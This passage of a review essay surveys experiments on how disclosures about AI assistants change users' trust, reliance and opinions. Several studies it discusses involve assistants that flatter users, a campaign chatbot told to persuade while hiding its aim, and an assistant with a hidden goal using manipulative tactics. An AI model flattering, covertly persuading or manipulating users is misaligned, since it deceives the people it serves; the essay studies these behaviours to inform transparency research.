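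That pattern may have arisen because some participants picked high answers to everything, including the knowledge questions. Xu and colleagues measured knowledge by asking people how well they knew technical terms, and those who claimed to know more also rated Neo as more socially intelligent, more appealing and creepier. Someone who likes a chatbot more wouldn't normally find it creepier too. If these participants gave high ratings regardless, an explanation of the system would have had little room to raise them. More than half of the sample also said they worked in computing or AI, so they weren't a typical group of users.

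The content of the explanation probably mattered too. It was close to a product description. It said that Neo could understand language and emotions, which makes Neo sound impressive, and that Neo did not record sensitive information or track the user's location. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by van Straten and colleagues, in which transparency meant telling eight- and nine-year-olds that a robot lacked human psychological capacities. Those children liked the robot less and saw it as less human.

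An earlier study had a similar result to the Neo experiment. According to Xu and colleagues, Wang and Benbasat found that users judged an online shopping adviser more competent and more benevolent when it explained the reasoning behind its recommendations. A good reason for recommending one camera over another is a sign of ability, so this kind of transparency can directly raise perceived ability.

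### Five matches promised, two delivered

Yuan Sun and colleagues deliberately controlled whether a system met people's expectations, which none of the experiments above did. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes their study, which used a fake dating site. They recruited 227 single people in the United States, who answered questions about themselves and learned that the site normally produced five "Top Picks". Each person then got two, five or ten, with a message pointing out any difference from the usual five. Participants could ask for more information about the results before rating their trust.

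People who got the promised five matches trusted the site without any explanation. A simple explanation raised trust among those who got ten, but those who got two needed a more detailed one. This last result appears to conflict with Kizilcec's finding that too much detail destroys trust after a disappointment. But the two systems showed people different things, and users have less to dispute in details of how a site finds matches than in a list of classmates' marks.

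The gain among people who got ten picks is also odd if more picks mean better performance. Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people with too many matches may worry that their criteria are too broad. People might then need reassurance whether they get more or fewer matches than they expected. Each of the nine experimental groups had only about 25 people, and Penn State gives no effect sizes, so the comparison between simple and detailed explanations is tentative. The ratings also measured trust, and people could not test whether any of the picks would make a good partner.

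### How the two mechanisms combine

Demystification and expectation mismatch can operate at the same time, which may be why similar explanations produce opposite results. To illustrate, suppose that a user's estimate of a system's accuracy is a weighted average, *wr* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *r* is the accuracy suggested by the latest result, *m* is the accuracy suggested by the user's idea of how the system works, and *w* is the weight given to the result.

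An explanation can change *m*. It can also reduce *w*, because people who know how a system works have less need to judge it by a single result. If *m* changes from *m*₀ to *m*₁ and *w* from *w*₀ to *w*₁, the estimate changes by:

(1 − *w*₁)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (*w*₀ − *w*₁)(*m*₀ − *r*)

The term containing *m*₁ − *m*₀ is demystification, and it is negative when the system's real workings are less impressive than the user had imagined. The term containing *m*₀ − *r* is expectation mismatch. When *w* falls, this second term is positive after a disappointing result and negative after a surprisingly good one.

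In the example below, a user imagines a system that is right 80% of the time and reads an explanation that suggests 70%. The weight on the latest result drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

| | Result suggests 50% | Result suggests 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate before the explanation | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Change from demystification | −5 | −5 |
| Change from expectation mismatch | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Estimate after the explanation | 60% | 80% |

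The same unflattering explanation raises one user's estimate of a system's ability and lowers another's. The mood meter followed this pattern. Its coloured words revealed that its method was crude, and they made users judge it less by whether the dial had been right about their own text.

In Kizilcec's experiment, students who got the grade they expected had *r* close to *m*₀, so the mismatch part was near zero. Their trust did not fall, which suggests that the grading algorithm's workings were about as impressive as they had assumed. Neo's explanation may have raised *m*, particularly for people who had no clear idea of how a chatbot works. The model is too flexible for these results to confirm it, since nobody measured *m* or *w*. To test it, researchers could first ask users how they think a system works, then randomly assign both the explanation and the quality of the first result.

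It also gives a more specific prediction for the students in the peer-agent experiment. They read the description before meeting their partner, so they had no result to explain away. Any fall in perceived ability would have to occur because the description was less impressive than they had imagined, or because the partner then didn't live up to it.

### Showing the model's "thinking"

Many current assistants display text labelled as thinking before they answer. This text looks like an explanation of how the system works, but it may not describe what produced the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested such displays on 234 people who asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For five seconds before each reply, one group saw a statement about offering emotional support, another saw a statement about relying on expertise and evidence,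 and a third saw neither.

All three groups received advice generated from the same instructions. The "thinking" came from a separate request for a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions, so it was a short disclosure of the chatbot's design, presented as reasoning.

Perceived competence did not change significantly. It averaged 5.58 out of 7 with the expertise statement, 5.29 with the emotional one and 5.19 with neither, so there was no sign of the fall expected from demystification. A combined score for understanding and trust was 72 out of 100 with the expertise statement and 62 without any thinking (p = 0.03). Three of the four questions behind that score were about whether the chatbot understood the user, and only one was about trust.

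The statements about expertise did not improve the advice, so any extra trust in it was unjustified. The emotional statements caused some disappointment. One participant liked the basic answer but had expected something more empathetic and personal after reading the thinking. A disclosure can evidently create false expectations as well as correct them, and the vaguer description in the peer-agent study may also have created some.

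### Showing that the answer could have been different

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Users who see only one answer may not realise this. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people GPT-4's answers in three formats: one answer, ten answers at once, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. Measures of trust, workload and how human the model seemed did not differ significantly between the formats, but a study of 19 people could have detected only a large effect.

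The interviews are more informative. One person who had asked who invented the lightbulb thought the model was reliable because its ten answers were so similar. Another thought the variety showed broad knowledge, but said their trust would fall if the answers often disagreed. The answers did disagree on a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. Some named the wrong woman, and a few contradicted themselves within a paragraph.

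Here, transparency gives users evidence about how accurate each answer is. They have reason to be more confident when the model's ten answers agree, although it can repeat the same mistake ten times, and good reason to be less confident when the answers disagree. A display like this might be useful even if average trust stays the same, because it could lower trust in the puzzle answers and raise it in the lightbulb answers. Most of these experiments report an average trust score, which wouldn't show those changes.

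### What the pooled studies add

Researchers who pool studies of explanation and trust find a moderate positive relationship on average, though explanation is only one of several influences on trust. Such a correlation can also arise if people who already trust a system find its explanations clearer. The average covers results as different as those for the soldier detector, where explanation raised trust too much, and the text classifier, where explanation lowered it. It is a reason to doubt any general claim that explaining a system makes people trust it less, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a particular explanation.

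Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on whether explanations help people make better decisions when choosing between categories. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that make a model's outputs easier to understand. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people working alone. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so even this small gain may be overstated. The kind of explanation made no significant difference.

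Haag measured performance, and an explanation could change many people's opinion of a system without changing how well they use it. If their trust rose or fell equally for good and bad advice, they would accept or reject more of both, and the gains and losses would largely cancel out.

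## Telling users about an assistant's values, traits or flattery

Unlike a grading algorithm, a conversational assistant has a character. It agrees or objects, sounds warm or dry, and favours some views of the world over others, so a developer who told users about its design would have to mention some of this. Researchers have tested three such messages. A chart of an assistant's values seems to have reduced reliance, a forecast of a chatbot's traits was associated with higher trust, and a warning that an assistant flatters people lowered trust without clearly reducing the assistant's influence on people's judgement.

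### A chart of the assistant's values

People accept many of the suggestions that AI writing tools offer, and these tend to pull their writing towards Western norms. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would accept less AI text if they thought of the AI as having values. In the study, 76 people in the United States and 73 in India each wrote two short pieces, such as a description of a favourite food or an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

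To fill the chart, the researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, at least ten times each and used the average or most common answer. According to these answers, the AI considered family, friends and work very important, had no interest in politics, and went to religious services once a year. Gao and colleagues wanted a simple way to present the AI as having a point of view, and they don't claim that these are the model's real values.

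| Group | What happened before writing | People | AI's share of the final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Answered the values survey themselves | 40 | 36.4% |
| Chart only | Saw the AI's values | 39 | 23.8% |
| Survey, then chart | Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 34 | 29.7% |
| Comparison | Answered the survey, then saw their answers beside the AI's | 36 | 32.2% |

The last column is the proportion of characters that came from AI suggestions. Gao and colleagues report an average relative fall of 20% across the groups that saw a chart. This is a drop of about eight percentage points.

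Only the chart-only group differed significantly from the baseline (*d* of about 0.4), and a single test across all four groups found no significant difference (p = 0.13). The degrees of freedom also suggest that the researchers treated each essay as coming from a different person, although everyone wrote two. Someone who relies heavily on the AI's suggestions in one essay will probably do so in the other, so this overstates the certainty of the result. But Indian writers took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans 18%, so accounting for country would remove a lot of noise. Judging by the published averages for each country, the two corrections would roughly cancel out.

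A bigger problem is that the baseline group answered 15 questions about their values before writing, while the chart-only group answered them afterwards. The one significant result therefore compares groups that differ in both the chart and the timing of the survey. Answering the survey first may make people readier to let the AI finish their sentences. The baseline and survey-then-chart groups differ only in the chart, and the gap between them (36.4% against 29.7%) is not significant (p = 0.11).

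Gao and colleagues expected the side-by-side comparison to reduce reliance most, but it reduced reliance least. They suggest that seeing an AI's values beside your own makes the AI seem more like a person, and so easier to trust. Or people may have found it crude to see their beliefs reduced to bars and ignored the chart. But the comparison group didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups that saw a chart, so there may be no real difference to explain. The two groups that took the survey and then saw a chart also had similar results, so taking the survey could explain the smaller reduction as much as seeing the comparison.

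If the chart did work, it probably wasn't by helping writers spot biased suggestions, because they saw few objectionable ones. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort all 21,557 suggestions by whether they supported, contradicted or had nothing to do with each value in the chart. On average, 91% were neutral towards a given value. About 30% supported the importance of family, which is hard to avoid in writing about festivals, but over 98% were neutral about politics and about religion's importance.

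A more likely explanation is that the chart prompted people to write more personally. About 60% of the chart-only group's essays included personal or specific details, such as a cornbread recipe that the women of a small town coveted, compared with 39% in the baseline group.

Among writers who saw the chart, those whose values were further from the AI's relied on it less. They may have been reacting to the chart, but Gao and colleagues did not look for the same link in the baseline group, who never saw it. That group took the same survey, so the data to check already exist. If the link is just as strong there, the chart did not cause it.

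Participants in this experiment did not rate how much they trusted the AI or how able they thought it was. A writer can consider an AI competent and still not want its words in a story about a grandmother's cooking. The instructions asked people to use their own words, so lower reliance was arguably an improvement, whether or not their view of the AI's ability changed.

### A forecast of a chatbot's personality

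Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used measurements from inside the model instead of survey answers. They asked 80 people in the United States to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and then chat with it for ten minutes. Before chatting, 42 saw a forecast of the personality their instructions would produce. The other 38 saw only definitions of the personality traits.

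A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Traits such as empathy tend to correspond to particular directions in the space of these numbers. To find the empathy direction, the researchers used a second model to write five pairs of opposite instructions (respond with compassion, respond with detachment) and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. They ran the chatbot's model, the small Llama-3.2-3B, on every combination, which gave 400 replies. A third model scored the replies for empathy, and the researchers dropped those that didn't fit the instructions they were generated under. They then calculated the empathy direction, *b*, by subtracting the average activations of the unempathetic replies from those of the empathetic ones.

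For a new set of instructions, the researchers took the activations at its last word or word fragment, *a*, and measured how far they point in that direction:

score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖*b*‖ is the length of *b*. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if *b* is (3, 4) and *a* is (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. The researchers then divided this score by the highest one they could get from instructions written to be as empathetic as possible. If the highest score were 5, the user would see that the chatbot was 40% empathetic. A circular chart showed eight pairs of opposite traits, with desirable traits in green and undesirable ones in red.

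To check the scores, Karny and colleagues generated instructions to show each trait at five levels. The scores followed the requested level well for empathy and toxicity, moderately for flattery, and poorly for making things up, where the level explained only 34% of the variation. This check shows how well the forecast reflects the instructions, but not whether the chatbot behaves that way in a conversation.

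After the chat, people who had seen the forecast rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (*d* = 0.46, p = 0.042). They were no more confident than the others that they could predict its unintended behaviour. They also rewrote their instructions no more often, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots.

The paper presents the trust result as an increase, but the forecast group was already more trusting before it saw anything. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations beforehand, compared with 0.46 at the end. The change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). I read these results as showing no sign of a fall in trust, though a study of 80 people could easily have missed a small one.

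Even that is a little surprising, because the forecast was worse than many users had expected. Before seeing it, they guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, and on average they expected more honesty and less flattery than the forecast showed. One user had explicitly asked for honesty, saw a low forecast for it, and then got false information from the chatbot. The size of these misjudgements is doubtful, though, because a forecast of 100% corresponds to the most extreme instructions the researchers could generate, and users had no such reference point when they guessed a score out of 10.

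Trust may have held up because people chose the design themselves. That can't explain the gap between the groups, since everyone wrote their own instructions, but it could explain why the forecast didn't lower trust. These users were checking whether their own decisions had taken effect, whereas users who read a company's description of its assistant learn about someone else's decisions. One wrote proudly that the character "delivered the messages exactly the way I wrote prompts". Karny and colleagues likewise suggest that trust came from seeing how instructions turn into behaviour.

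To test this, researchers would need to have half the participants build a chatbot, give the other half a ready-made one, and show the forecast to half of each group. If authorship matters, the forecast should raise trust more among people who built their own. Until someone runs that experiment, we can infer little from the result about disclosures on assistants that users didn't build, including the accounts of intended behaviour that some developers publish.

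### Why people trust an assistant that flatters them

Users have good reason to want to know whether an assistant tends to flatter them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as favouring validation, flattery or agreement with the user's presumed views over balanced and critical engagement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the effects of AI flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version were about 25%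 surer that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who had talked to the other version.

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more. The trust questions, listed in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covered two kinds of trust. "Performance trust" is about whether the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, so it comes close to perceived ability. "Moral trust" is about qualities such as truthfulness, consideration, genuineness and integrity. Across the experiments that compared flattering and non-flattering AI replies, flattery raised performance trust by 6 to 8% and moral trust by 6 to 9%.

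The comparison was with an AI that took the other side, so these figures could reflect a penalty for disapproval as much as a reward for flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested an ordinary assistant. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, a mildly flattering version, a strongly flattering version, and one that put accuracy before agreement. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.26 for the default and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version. Neither flattering version was trusted significantly more than the default.

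So adding flattery may do little to raise trust in an assistant, while reducing flattery lowers it, probably because the assistant is already agreeable by default. On one test, the default assistant sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, and the researchers acknowledge that either change could have put people off.

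Users' trust did not match the versions' reliability here. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test, but when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default with 60% and the strongly flattering version with 9%. A disclosure that lowered trust in the flattering versions would bring users' trust closer to how reliable those versions are.

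Noticing an assistant's flattery may not be enough to lower users' trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found about as many positive reactions as serious concerns, at just under 10% each. Only 1.3% of the discussions reported a problem with trust. Some users welcomed the validation, and one defended it by saying it had really helped someone going through a divorce.

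### Warning labels on a flattering assistant

The 2025 version of the flattery paper suggested disclaimers as a possible remedy, on the grounds that people stop trusting a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the idea on 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the same flattering version of GPT-4o, and a random three-quarters of them saw a banner above the chat throughout:

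- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery label said that the chatbot was AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm label repeated the flattery warning and said that research had shown "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two labels, as *d* compared with no label. For scale, the first column shows the effect of flattery itself in the earlier live-chat experiment, converted to *d* from the published coefficients and confidence intervals.

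| Outcome | Flattery instead of disapproval | Flattery label | Harm label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived quality of replies | +0.33 | no significant change | −0.14 |
| Performance trust | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief of being in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

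This is better evidence than anything in the peer-agent study that describing an assistant's behaviour can lower performance trust, or trust in its abilities. The researchers randomly assigned people to large groups and didn't sort them afterwards by something the label could have changed. The effect is small, and for the flattery label it is only just significant (p = 0.049). Moral trust fell somewhat more, as one would expect if a message about honesty lowered moral trust and part of that effect carried over to judgements of competence.

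But the label describes a fault, because a system that agrees with users when they are wrong gives worse advice. Readers therefore had a direct reason to lower their opinion of its ability. A disclosure such as "I am designed to push back on your ideas" gives them no such reason, so the result can't be generalized to all design disclosures.

The experiment also doesn't show that trust became better calibrated, even though lower trust was the right response to this assistant. Every participant talked to a flattering assistant, so we can't tell whether the banner helped people recognise flattery or would have lowered trust just as much in an assistant that gave balanced advice. Including a group that saw the same banner with a balanced assistant would have settled this.

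The title's claim that labels do not change the assistant's influence is slightly stronger than the results support. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a label had no meaningful effect on influence only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of *d* = 0.15 or more. The basic and harm labels met this standard for willingness to repair the conflict, but the flattery label did not, because its interval reached 0.17. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the flattery and harm labels reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a modest benefit remains possible.

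The contrast between opinion and influence is also weaker than it looks from the significance tests. The harm label lowered performance trust by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.09, which are nearly the same, though only the first effect is significant.

The evidence for the gap is stronger when the labels' effects are compared with the harm they were meant to undo. The labels removed about a third of the boost that flattery gave to performance trust and over half of the boost to moral trust, but only about an eighth of the boost to people's belief that they were right. These fractions are rough because they combine two experiments, the first of which compared the flattering AI with a disapproving one. Still, a company could add such a label, see trust fall in its surveys, and wrongly conclude that it had protected its users.

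Cheng and colleagues had already found something similar when they varied whether people thought a reply came from a human or an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. None of the labels changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and flattery may influence people through those feelings. Research on human flattery has found that it influences people even when they recognise it as insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it is flattering them. I would add that a user who stops trusting the assistant still has the arguments it gave. If it points out that your sister was late first, that remains a reason to feel wronged.

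### Opinion, reliance and influence

These experiments mostly measured different things, so their results can't contradict each other as directly as their headlines suggest.

| | Values chart | Personality forecast | Flattery and harm labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived ability | not measured | not measured | fell slightly |
| Trust | not measured | higher, but partly so beforehand | moral trust fell |
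| Reliance | fell in one group of three | not measured | people less likely to say they would return |
| Influence on the user's views | not measured | not measured | no reliable change |

The two results on trust point in opposite directions, but the messages also differed. The banner warned people about a fault in an assistant that someone else had set up, while the forecast showed people what their own instructions would do. There is no reason to expect both to affect trust in the same way.

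It is harder to explain why the writers seem to have changed what they did, while the judgement of the people with a conflict hardly moved. One difference is that the writers could decide on each suggestion, which appeared in grey, separate from their own text, and went into the essay only if they pressed Tab. Someone who has become a little warier, or a little keener to use their own words, can act on that every few seconds. But a user's belief that they were in the right builds up over a conversation, and they may never notice a point at which to refuse it.

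If this is correct, general descriptions of an assistant should affect reliance most when users accept or reject its output piece by piece, as with code suggestions or document edits, and least when users talk with it about their own lives. This is only a guess, because it rests on comparing two experiments that differ in many other ways, and the writing result is itself uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This suggests a different kind of warning. A notice on a particular reply, saying that the reply considers only the user's side, would give people something specific to check as they read it. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the assistant itself, for example by having it ask questions before taking a side. That would address the cause, but users might trust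 the improved assistant less if Naveed and Fain's results apply here.

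## Telling users what an assistant is trying to achieve

The labels describing the assistant's habit of flattery lowered trust but barely changed what people believed about their own conflicts. Notices that disclose an assistant's goal, such as selling a more expensive laptop or winning support for a policy, have had much larger effects on people's opinions.

Like the shopping assistant's commission, a hidden goal is a reason to doubt an assistant's good will, but not obviously its ability. A user who thinks the assistant is working for the shop should discount its advice on which laptop to buy, but could still trust it to convert the price into euros. If the user's doubts spread to the assistant's ability, they will stop trusting the conversion too.

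### A campaign chatbot that shows its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effects of disclosing a chatbot's purpose in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6-terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. They chose policies on which an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively large shifts in opinion, so the results don't show how persuasive a chatbot is on an average issue.

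One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout, explaining that they were talking to an AI. The third group's card also disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions, and that it had been told to hide its aim. The server running the chatbot never received the group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to what each group had been shown.

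People's opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed the chatbot's purpose. After adjusting for starting opinions, disclosing the purpose reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI notice alone, with a margin of error of about 2.4. The standardised effect is small (*d* = 0.25), but the reduction is about half of the shift seen with the AI notice alone.

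The AI notice alone made no detectable difference, probably because people learned nothing new from it. Even in the group with no notice, 98% knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

About 79% of the third group remembered that the card had disclosed the chatbot's intent. If the disclosure affected only these people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

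Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result through persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about how and why others try to influence them. In Friestad and Wright's 1994 model, recognising an attempt to persuade changes what a message means to people. They may first take a statistic as helpful information, then start looking for flaws in it once they see it as part of a campaign. A notice should therefore help most when people would not have spotted the attempt themselves.

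The table gives average ratings calculated from the published coefficients. Ratings run from 1 to 7, except for warmth, which runs from 0 to 100. The last column compares the two groups that saw a notice.

| Rating after the chat | No notice | AI notice | AI and purpose notice | Effect of disclosing purpose (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised the attempt to persuade | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 | +0.49 |
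| Argued back in their head | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 | +0.31 |
| Thought the chatbot tried to manipulate them | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 | +0.36 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 | −0.22 |
| Anger | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Found the campaign's approach acceptable | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 | −0.24 |

Persuasion knowledge changed the most, but that measure is close to a memory test, because people who had read that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion then agreed that it had tried to influence them. The rise in arguing back is more informative, and the chat logs support it. In the third group, 15.5% of people typed an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced", about twice the share in the other two groups. Anger hardly changed, so people seem to have resisted more by looking for flaws than by getting annoyed.

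Even so, the ratings can't establish that arguing back caused the smaller shift. People gave these ratings after reporting their final opinion, and someone who has just reported an unchanged opinion may remember arguing more than they did.

In the first row's study, people who saw no notice scored 4.63 on recognising the persuasion, above the midpoint of 4, and the study had presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Most of them must have had some idea of what was going on, so it is unclear why the notice still put people off. A plain statement may make people scrutinise an argument when a vague suspicion doesn't. Or people may have been put off by learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. The notice disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A notice about an openly persuasive chatbot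 might have a weaker effect, because there would be no concealment to disclose.

People became warier, but the third group still leaned towards disagreeing that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, and still felt more warm than cold towards it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask participants how able or well-informed the chatbot seemed. Their closest measure was how much people felt they had learned, on which the third group scored somewhat lower. The halved shift in opinion doesn't show that people thought the chatbot was less able, since they could admire its skill and still discount its arguments.

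Users who learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them with information learn about its motives, and they also have some reason to doubt its accuracy. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking when the model was told to persuade with information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Flagging manipulation as it happens

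Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked about both good will and ability. They had 488 people in the United States seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and chose from 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

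About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a tag. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden goal it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label kept a count of the tactics.

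On a 100-point scale, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal without the flags and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the flags also judged the assistant and its advice less favourably on all ten 1-to-7 rating questions. For example, they rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30). The table shows eight of the other ratings, and its last column gives the difference between the groups after Smith and colleagues told all participants about the manipulation.

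| Judgement | Without flags | With flags | Difference (*d*) | Difference after everyone knew (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 | not measured |
| It was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 | not measured |
| It was sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 | not measured |
| It was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 | not measured |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 | not measured |
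| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 | −0.57 | −0.44 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Smith and colleagues say the smaller fall in the "capable" rating suggests that participants "did not necessarily see the manipulative agent as less competent". But that rating still fell by a full point, and the change was significant after a correction for ten comparisons. The figures support the weaker claim that perceived ability fell less than perceived good will. The two effects differ by 0.32, with a margin of error of at most about 0.26, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

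How much less it fell depends on what people took "capable" to mean. Mayer and colleagues address this ambiguity by adding "to do what?" to questions about trust. A participant could rate an assistant as highly capable because it manipulates people skilfully, while thinking it a poor adviser. The accuracy item avoids this ambiguity, and its score fell further, by 0.68. "Reliable" is harder to classify, since it could describe a machine that works every time or a person who won't let you down.

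Learning the assistant's purpose also can't explain all of the fall in perceived ability. The flags gave users evidence about the quality of the replies by pointing to particular sentences and explaining what was wrong with them. The assistant also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so the conversations diverged after the third reply. People who saw flags may therefore have been rating a different conversation from people who didn't.

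People in the group using DISARM did not resist very openly. In 40.5% of their 1,927 messages they carried on without pushback, in 28.4% they argued with the content of the advice, and in fewer than 5% they challenged the assistant's motives. Some of these messages came before the first flag, so the 40.5% figure overstates how often people ignored one.

### Rating the same advice again

At the end, Smith and colleagues told both groups that the assistant had been instructed to manipulate them and revealed its hidden goal. Everyone then rated the advice again.

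For people who had seen no flags, this is a separate test of purpose disclosure. They had finished the conversation, so both ratings were of the same advice. After they learned why the assistant had given it, their average rating for its accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and for its helpfulness from 4.74 to 4.09.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The explanation covered the assistant's tactics as well as its goal, and no group answered the questions twice without hearing the explanation. Participants may also feel they should change their answer when researchers reveal something damaging and immediately repeat a question.

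The group that had seen flags lowered its ratings by less, because the flags had already revealed much of the manipulation, but it still rated the advice's accuracy lower, at 3.15 against 3.93 for the group without flags. About two-thirds of the original gap remained even though both groups now knew about the manipulation. Perhaps the flags had shown people which sentences to distrust. Or perhaps the people without flags, whose beliefs had moved by 15 points, still thought well of advice that had led them to a conclusion they now held. In that case, disclosing the purpose after the conversation undoes only part of the damage.

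Some of the distrust spread to other assistants, and the flags most clearly affected belief in assistants' good will. Participants rated AI assistants in general before and after the study. Their agreement that assistants give useful, competent advice fell from 5.22 to 4.84 in the group with flags and from 5.26 to 5.04 in the group without. The difference between these falls wasn't significant. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with flags but only from 4.60 to 4.54 without them, a significant difference.

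### One chatbot with three stated motives

To separate purpose from tactics, researchers need to keep the assistant the same and change only what people are told about its motives. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. Participants all used the same conversational AI, after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Zewe reports in the MIT news article *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that the AI offered mental health support.

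People who perceived a caring motive rated the AI as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The statement described only motives and the underlying system was identical, so the higher rating for doing its job makes this experiment the best evidence that a stated purpose can affect how capable people think an AI is.

The finding is less clear-cut than the design because it concerns the motive people perceived, and some will have disbelieved the statement they read. Someone who found the conversation useful might have concluded that the chatbot cared about them. Grouping people by perceived motive would then make it look as if the motive had led to good performance, when good performance had led people to perceive the motive. Comparing people by the statement they read would avoid this problem, which resembles the sorting problem in the peer-agent study.

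People's expectations may also change the replies they get. Someone who believes a chatbot cares about them may confide more, and a language model can write a more useful reply when it has more information. In that case, the higher performance rating would be partly deserved, even though the software was the same.

### Assistants with mixed goals

Few AI products are instructed to manipulate their users, but many have goals that only partly match what the user wants. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people can see an assistant weighing those goals. Each of the 290 participants took part in one of five scenarios. In two, the participant negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In another, an AI sales agent had information that a mid-priced laptop would suit the customer well, but its goal was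 to sell a more expensive one.

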